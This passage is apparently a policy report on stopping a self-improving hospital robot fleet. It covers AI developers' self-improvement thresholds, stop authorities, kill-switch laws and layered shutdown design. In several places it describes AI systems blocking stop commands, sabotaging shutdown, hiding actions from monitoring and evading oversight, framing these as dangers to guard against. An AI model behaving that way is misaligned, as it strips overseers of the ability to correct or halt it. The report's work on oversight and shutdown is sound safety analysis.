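A manager who wanted to keep the robots running could choose a figure from the bottom of the table. The hospital can guard against this by agreeing on the figure in advance, or by requiring those who want to continue to show that the probability is below the threshold.

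OpenAI applied this kind of burden of proof in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that one of its models, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary but said it had made work on stronger safeguards more urgent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have delayed OpenAI's response by several weeks.

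#### Losses without a limit

If the possible loss has no upper bound, C/L approaches zero and the slightest suspicion would justify a stop. This rule doesn't help a hospital, because stopping the fleet can also lead to deaths. Such cases are better left out of the calculation and given a fixed response, as in the criterion on interference.

Even a finite estimate depends on whose losses it includes. If the €100 million covers only the hospital's own losses, and a fleet out of control would do another €100 million of damage to other organisations, the threshold for society is 0.5% rather than 1%, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would stop relying on the fleet too late.

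The rule also assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If the stop came too late to prevent half the loss, it would save only €50 million, and the threshold would rise to 2%. This smaller saving is a reason to make stops faster.

#### Waiting for information

The example so far assumes that the hospital must decide at once whether to stop. In practice, it could run a few tests first and avoid a needless stop if they showed that the alarm was false. But some of the harm could happen during the tests.

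Suppose the tests take an hour and always give the right answer, and 5% of the €100 million loss would occur in that hour if the fault were real. After an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being real, waiting costs

0.087 × (€1 million + €5 million) ≈ €0.52 million

Testing before stopping costs the unprepared hospital less than the €1 million cost of stopping at once, so it should test first. For the prepared hospital, the same wait costs about €0.44 million and an immediate stop only €0.1 million, so it should stop and run the tests afterwards.

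The intermediate responses make waiting safer. If porters take over the medicines during that hour, they can reduce the loss that occurs before the results arrive. But waiting is only worthwhile if staff can still stop the robots afterwards, which may not be possible once the fleet has begun to block stop commands.

### How AI developers define dangerous self-improvement

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written thresholds for a related danger, that AI could speed up AI research and help produce ever stronger successors. These thresholds apply to models in a laboratory, not to robots at work. They mostly concern what a model can do or how fast research is moving, whereas the hospital's criteria mostly concern what its robots have done. Still, they show how hard it is to put a limit on self-improvement into words.

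OpenAI sets the upper of its two levels, Critical, at fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In OpenAI's example, an advance that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four, and the company would have to sustain that pace for several months.

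Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a single threshold, which the company can meet in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. The policy gives the example of a year in which the resources behind a model effectively grow ninefold; at double that rate, they would grow 81-fold.

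Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It distinguishes acceleration, where AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past, from automation, where AI could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

| Developer | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as a capable research engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
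| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Replacement of its research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | A published risk analysis, with delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google, acceleration | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Stronger security, and a safety review before external or high-risk internal use |
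| Google, automation | Full automation of any such team at comparable cost | The same, with a higher recommended level of security |

A laboratory whose progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. Google gives no figure for "substantially". The responses differ even more than the thresholds. Only OpenAI's requires a halt, and only until the company has specified safeguards it considers adequate. Google's safety review covers release and high-risk internal use, so the company could keep developing a model that had crossed its threshold, provided it considered the model's security adequate.

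Two ideas in Google's framework would suit a hospital. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, because a model might cross a critical level between two assessments. It also tracks a lower level, at which a model is capable enough of evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out significant harm to human control. When a model reaches that level, Google assesses its risks periodically rather than stopping it. The framework also lets Google move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That makes sense when the alert was too cautious, but it also makes it easy for Google to avoid acting on a valid alert.

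These definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold. The company based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic had revised the definition in July, and admitted then that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

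The Hugging Face intrusion led to a similar dispute over OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought it might require proof of a more serious type of vulnerability. The definition refers to attacks of "all severity levels" on "many" well-protected systems, and both quoted terms are open to interpretation.

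Critics object that the companies also judge their own results. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations helped to test one OpenAI model for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold. A review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. OpenAI’s definitions may change because the company is rewriting its framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August.

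### No agreed threshold for an emergency

Developers use company thresholds to decide when to protect or pause a model. Governments and emergency services need a threshold for when an incident has become an emergency, but in July 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear one. Published company frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Governments had no common way to analyse a loss of control, and experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to one and which warning signs were best.

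Without an agreed threshold, two hospitals with the same faulty update could respond differently, and a health ministry would have no basis for overruling either. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. Their report concerns general-purpose AI, but a robot fleet that serves many hospitals would need the same measures.

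Later proposals have addressed part of the gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that countries adopt shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, along with oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. A review is a weaker measure than an emergency response, and governments would decide whether to make the standards law.

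### Fixed triggers or judgement at the time

The main argument for fixing triggers in advance is that people decide badly when stopping is expensive. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND says that companies would have an incentive not to use a kill switch even if they had one, because a shutdown is costly. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff at OpenAI responded to an alert in June by advising that the test could continue.

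Anthropic's original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, included a fixed trigger that required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) says it made the change partly because its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this had largely not happened. And some protections the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

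Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor about to have one already has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but that decision would rest on its judgement and no longer on a set trigger.

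According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The competitive argument against pausing still has some merit, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But the argument weakens as more companies adopt it, because if every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, none has to stop first. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework left room to release even a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

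Anthropic and OpenAI both now want common rules. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models with unacceptable risks. OpenAI proposes shared thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

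Companies sometimes stop work voluntarily, to their own disadvantage, when no fixed trigger seems to require it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Supporters of case-by-case judgement can cite these pauses, but the pauses aren't evidence that a company would stop when it stood to lose its position in the market.

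AI developers' competitive argument for dropping a fixed trigger mostly doesn't apply to a hospital, because no rival gains control of its wards when its robots stop. Triggers can still be ambiguous, but the hospital can reduce this problem by choosing ones that staff can observe directly. OpenAI adopted such a trigger in November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, so nobody has to estimate how dangerous the model is.

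For the delivery fleet, events of this kind include a blocked stop command, a rollback that fails on two robots and an unapproved change to how the robots detect people. Each should trigger a full stop without a meeting. Staff would still need to use judgement for clusters of complaints, unusual test results and anything the hospital had not foreseen. They should be free to stop the robots when no trigger has applied, but not to cancel a stop that a trigger requires. The hospital will sometimes need to revise its triggers, but it should do so only while none of them is active, so that nobody can relax a threshold once the fleet has crossed it.

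## Deciding who may order a stop

A nurse who sees a robot push past a patient at 3 a.m. needs to know whether she may stop that robot, whether she may stop all 200 robots in the hospital's fleet, and whom to call if she may not. Fixed triggers determine when the hospital must stop its fleet, but not who gives the order. The stop authority is the person or body with the legal power to give it. A hospital needs more than one stop authority because the people who can act fastest usually know the least about the cause of a problem.

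### Six candidates

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a candidate who already knows of the danger.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker beside the robot | Seconds | Sees the danger but not its cause | Wants to stay safe but may fear blame | Pranks and needless stops |
| Operator, here the hospital | Minutes | Knows its wards, logs and porters | Pays for the stop, so may wait too long | Low, since a needless stop hurts the hospital itself |
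| Maker | Minutes to hours | Knows the software and sees faults at several sites | May lose sales | Could threaten a stop in a contract dispute |
| Cloud provider | Minutes | Knows its servers but not the wards | Wants to keep the customer and avoid liability | Could cut off the wrong customers |
| Regulator | Hours to weeks | Can compare hospitals but relies on company data | Protects the public but feels political pressure | Could punish a company for political reasons |
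| Court | Days to years | Knows what the parties present | Independent, but waits for someone to sue | Rivals could sue to cause delay |

Workers may not press a stop button even when it is clearly marked. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone there could have stopped the escalator, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee did, and he died ten days later. To make staff more likely to act, the hospital has to train them to use the button and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

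People also misuse stops. One British train operator counted 219 deliberate false alarms in a year. Railways fine offenders and have limited what the alarm does. At a platform it applies the brakes, while between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

The hospital can limit the damage in the same way. It loses about a fifth of a delivery when one robot stops for ten minutes, and about 42 deliveries when all 200 do. Anyone should therefore be able to stop the robot in front of them, but only the manager on duty should be able to stop the whole fleet. Under a similar rule at California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order it.

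The manager on duty knows how many porters are available but depends on the maker to explain the software. Airlines also depend on aircraft manufacturers, but Perez points out that they employ their own engineers and can challenge the manufacturer, while an organisation that uses AI usually cannot inspect the model. He proposes giving such organisations access to the maker's test procedures. A hospital could require this access in its purchase contract now.

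A maker can stop a faulty update in every hospital that uses it. But the company with the legal duty to act may not be the one that runs the software. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still operates the model.

A cloud provider can shut down the server that prepares the nightly updates, but robots that store their skills on board would keep moving without new updates. The hospital would still need someone to stop them.

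Regulators and courts are slower, and some have less power than people assume. In the United States, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Labor Secretary ask a court for an order, but cannot shut the machine down. Lawsuits often come even later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. The suit came four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

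These candidates will sometimes disagree. If the maker orders a stop and the hospital wants to continue, the stop should stand until someone has reviewed it, since the hospital can make up late deliveries more easily than it can undo an injury.

### What stopped AI systems in the past

Perez also studied how often anyone had stopped a harmful AI system, and who had done it. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he fixed beforehand. He dropped 187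 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, someone had a usable stop but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place.

Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations were responsible for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system caused only 32.

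For the 632 incidents without a stop in place, Perez asked whether legal authority or technology was missing. Overall it was usually legal authority, but for agentic systems, which most resemble delivery robots, it was usually technology. He calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots.

| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
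|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| Agentic systems that caused physical harm | 2 | 22 |

The numbers in the lower rows are small, and Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance. Still, they suggest that a new law giving officials power over robots would achieve little unless someone also built robots that those officials could stop.

#### How far to trust the coding

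In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed the models' answers on five.

Perez acknowledges that the finding that the gap was usually legal depends heavily on how one classifies harm from AI-generated fakes on online platforms. One coding rule automatically counts this harm as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Leaving those 331 out would reduce the legal share from 80% to 58%, and counting them as technical would reduce it to 28%. Perez tested a smaller change, reversing only the 78 disputed cases that the rule had settled, and got a share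 between 68% and 77%.

Perez's own examples also show how hard the rules are to apply. He states that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so he codes a security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall as not stopped, even though the mall withdrew its robots within days. But he codes Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although one of the cars had already killed a pedestrian. The two codes are hard to reconcile, because both responses prevented later accidents and neither interrupted the first one.

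The database also leaves out many successful stops, because prevented harms rarely make the news. The 80% therefore describes reported incidents, not how often people fail to stop AI. The 340 unused stops are more useful to a hospital because they show that authority to order a stop is not enough. Someone also needs a duty to use that authority, which a fixed trigger provides.

### Robotaxis and other working precedents

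California can already stop a fleet of robots by suspending the operator's permits. On 24 October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless taxis after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. It had suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021. The department needs no technical link to the cars, because a company may not send them out without a permit.

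A health ministry could use the same approach by requiring a permit for every self-evolving fleet. It could then suspend one hospital's permit, or all permits for a faulty model, without knowing how to operate the robots. Each permit should require the hospital to have enough porters for urgent deliveries, so that the ministry can suspend it safely.

A recall can correct a fleet without stopping it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. A self-evolving fleet's next nightly update could undo such a correction, so a regulator should also order a freeze on updates.

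Giving someone at the scene the authority to order a stop is useless if the robot doesn't respond to them. Perez lists a case from 2022 in which a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

Regulators can act quickly when the law lets them act before they know the cause. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, all on preliminary evidence. Even so, the hospital group would make 12,000 deliveries during a two-day gap between regulators.

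### Powers over AI systems and models

Laws written for AI contain fewer powers of this kind. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those seven apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

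South Korea's law comes closest to providing an emergency switch. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But no single agency is in charge, so each might wait for another to act. In Vietnam, authorities can require a company to suspend a system temporarily after a serious incident.

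The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it, and that an organisation suspend its use of such a system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button, but national authorities can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling one already in use. The company has up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, the hospital's fleet would make 126,000 deliveries and install 21 updates. The duties on stop buttons and suspension may also not apply to the robots directly, since the 2026 amendment moved most high-risk rules for machinery out of the Act.

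The European Commission has a separate power to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. Such an order could affect a robot that uses the model to plan its work, even if nobody acts against the robot itself.

The United States has no law for stopping a running AI system, but its government has used export controls to stop one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July.

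### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the Homeland Security secretary order major developers to restrict, slow or shut down their models after an incident. Developers would have to maintain the ability to do so, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Possible triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown command, hides its actions from monitoring, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour.

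The order would have to be proportionate, so the department might first tell the company to disable one function. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Within 48 hours, it could ask the department to reconsider, but according to Perez it would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, after which the company could go to court. Perez criticises the bill for setting no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it.

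The bill would cover few systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. A hospital's delivery fleet would almost certainly fall below both limits, but an order could still affect the fleet if its planning software relied on a covered model. For such cases, the bill would let the department require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

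The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to customers, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its current term ends. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

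### California's proposal

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. He changed his position after the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the executive order he issued that September, in which he asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on how to require a kill switch. The order itself did not require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

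Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut them down, because an official who discovers during an emergency that a shutdown doesn't work has no time to fix it.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These rules are aimed at AI laboratories and would probably not cover a delivery fleet that learns better routes.

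All of this is a proposal. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and may change or ignore the recommendations. Newsom's successor will also have a role in the decision.

#### Reporting deadlines

An official can order a stop only after learning of the danger, so the recommendations would also shorten the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The table compares this with other deadlines. The last column shows how many deliveries the hospital's fleet would make within each deadline, but only to give a sense of scale, since these laws mostly cover AI developers.

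| Rule | Deadline | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 90,000 |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | 15 days | 90,000 |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 90,000 or 60,000 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 18,000 |
| California's proposal | 48 hours | 12,000 |
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 6,000 |

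A shorter deadline won't help if the law doesn't require a report. CalMatters says SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Perez finds that it also requires reports when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Members of the public can report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text from the California Legislature. The law doesn't specify what the office should do with a report, or give it the power to stop anything.

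### What each power could achieve, and how fast

| Power | What it can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| California permit suspension | One company's driverless cars in the state | By order, without waiting for a court |
| US aviation grounding | Every aircraft of one type in US airspace | At once, apart from flights already in the air |
| US export controls | Foreign access to a model, and in June 2026 all access | 90 minutes to comply |
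| South Korean emergency shutdown | A running AI system or service | On request, with no fixed deadline |
| EU national authority | An AI system on sale or in use | Up to 15 working days for the company to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Part or all of a covered model | As soon as practicable after an order |
| California's proposal | A dangerous system whose developer refuses to act | Immediately after an order |

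None of these public powers works as quickly as the nurse, who can stop one robot in seconds. They are useful when the operator refuses to act or the same fault affects many sites. A ministry should therefore not wait for proof of a fault's cause before acting, but it should limit its order to the sites and functions at risk.

### Objections to a public stop power

Governments could use a stop power against companies they dislike. In June 2026, the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify its order against Anthropic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the proposed federal power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. But the June order shows that officials can already stop a model without such a law, and under vaguer rules. Perez proposes that officials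 include in every order their reasons and the conditions for resuming service, and that each order expire after a short time unless they renew it. The company should also get a prompt review.

Court review only partly protects companies from overly broad stop orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later ruled was not contempt. Drilling rigs left the region, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A company may lose its business before it wins in court, which is a good reason to keep emergency orders short and narrow.

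Thierer also fears that companies will meet the government's minimum standard and stop trying to do better. A legal minimum could have that effect, but companies can compete on safety only if customers can compare products, and a hospital can't easily test whether a model will shut down. If developers had to demonstrate shutdown, the hospital would at least know whether it works.

An attacker who gained control of the remote stop could halt 250 deliveries an hour, perhaps during another attack. The federal bill avoids a single government switch by leaving the company to carry out each order, but attackers could still target the company's own controls. Perez argues that a system should check both who sent a command and whether that person has the authority to give it. The hospital could require two people to approve a remote stop of the whole fleet while letting anyone press the button on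 each robot. The second approval might take a minute or two, and staff could press the nearest buttons while they waited.

A stop order may also fail if the fleet's update server is abroad, because a local regulator may have no power over the company that runs it. Voluntary cooperation is possible but fragile. Security firms and internet registries worked together against Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force members to do anything because they would have quit. A regulator can stop robots more easily than software, since the robots and the hospital that runs them are always in some country. A regulator there can order the hospital to stop the robots and disconnect them from the foreign server.

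For a hospital, the most serious objection is that a shutdown may hurt the people who depend on the service. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, users the order did not cover also lost access. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is stopped. For the delivery fleet, that minimum would be the 1,800 urgent deliveries a day, which the hospital's 60 porters can make. A regulator should have this figure for each hospital before an emergency, so that it knows which hospitals can stop their robots at once and which need help first.

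## Building and testing a shutdown that works

The hospital needs several ways to stop its fleet, in case the robots keep moving after an order to stop, and it has to test these methods regularly. Because the robots learn, it also has to make sure they don't learn to avoid being stopped.

### Six layers, from one robot outward

No single switch stops everything a fleet does, so the hospital needs several layers, starting with the robot itself.

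| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button | The movement of one robot | That robot's computer, the other 199 robots and the updates |
| Loss-of-signal stop | Any robot that loses radio contact | Robots still in contact, and the updates |
| Fleet command | The movement of all 200 robots | The robots' computers and the update server |
| Frozen updates | New versions of the robots' skills | All deliveries, including any harmful skill the robots already have |
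| Revoked credentials | Access to lifts, doors and hospital software | Movement, and any work that needs no login |
| Cut computing power | Planning and learning on the servers | Robots that store their skills on board, and any copies elsewhere |

The stop button should cut power to the motors through its own wiring. If it only sends a message to the robot's main computer, it depends on the software that may have gone wrong.

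With a loss-of-signal stop, a transmitter sends each robot a short message several times a second, and the robot brakes automatically if no message arrives within a set time. The hospital can use the same mechanism for the fleet command, so that the manager on duty stops the robots by switching off the messages. A robot in a dead spot then stops too, and a broken network can't block the command. But every network failure would also stop all 200 robots at once, perhaps in corridors that porters need, much as Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout.

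Companies have begun to build the outer layers for software agents. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. At OpenAI, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The hospital's fleet would make 125 deliveries in that time, so the rule would suit an update server better than a robot in a crowded corridor.

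Cutting computing power is simple only if the hospital knows which computers to switch off. Scribner points out that strong AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch turns them off. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the centre says they would have to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

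Staff should normally use the layers in order, first stopping the robots, then freezing the updates, copying the records that investigators will need, and only then revoking credentials and cutting the servers' power. If they revoke the lift login first, for example, robots may get stuck inside the lifts. If the fleet is interfering with its own shutdown, staff should use every layer at once and accept a few blocked lifts.

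### How far a robot travels after losing its signal

A robot that has lost contact keeps moving until the timeout expires, and then needs more room to brake. If v is its speed, t the timeout and a the rate at which it slows down, the distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a timeout of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², travels 0.75 metres before it starts braking and 0.375 metres while braking, or about 1.1 metres in total.

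| Speed | Timeout | Braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 1.13 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 0.53 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s², with worn brakes | 1.50 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 0.29 m |

The lower speed comes from China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They advise a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报. At that speed, a robot would take a minute instead of 20 seconds to cover a 30-metre corridor, so the hospital might want the limit to apply only when someone is close.

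A shorter timeout also reduces the stopping distance, but it causes more needless stops. Suppose each robot loses its signal for more than half a second twice a day and for more than a tenth of a second 20 times a day, and loses a minute of work with each stop. Since a robot averages one delivery every 48 minutes, the fleet would lose about 8 deliveries a day with a 0.5-second timeout and about 83 with a 0.1-second timeout. Slowing down near people would give a shorter stopping distance than the 0.1-second timeout, without the extra stops.

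### Stop categories and safe states

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

| Category | What happens | Wheeled delivery robot | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses motor power at once | Halts if its brakes close without power | May fall |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses motor power | Slows down, then locks its wheels | Can kneel or sit first |
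| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps motor power | Stands still but could move again | Stays upright but could move again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has motor power can start moving again if its software fails. For a wheeled robot, category 0 is usually the simplest choice if springs close its brakes when the power is cut. If the brakes need power to close, the robot will coast, and on a ramp it may roll away.

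Cutting power to a balancing robot can injure the person the stop was meant to protect. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Makers said they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but few of these robots work near people yet.

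A category 1 stop gives the robot time to kneel, but kneeling relies on the robot's joints and balance software, and a fault in either may be the reason for the stop. A separate timer should therefore cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. According to the founder of Neura Robotics, the company's 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That would reduce the area in which it could hit someone, but staff would still need to keep clear.

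The safe state also depends on where the robot is and what it is carrying. A delivery robot that stops in a fire doorway could let smoke through, and one that stops in a lift could delay a patient on the way to surgery. A gripper should keep hold of a tray of blood samples when it loses power, but staff must be able to open it by hand if it has closed on someone's fingers. The hospital should write down a safe state for each of these situations and make sure one person can push a stopped robot aside.

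#### The missing standard for balancing robots

ISO, the international standards body, is writing safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 the standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft, which national members comment on. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They hope to publish it around May 2028.

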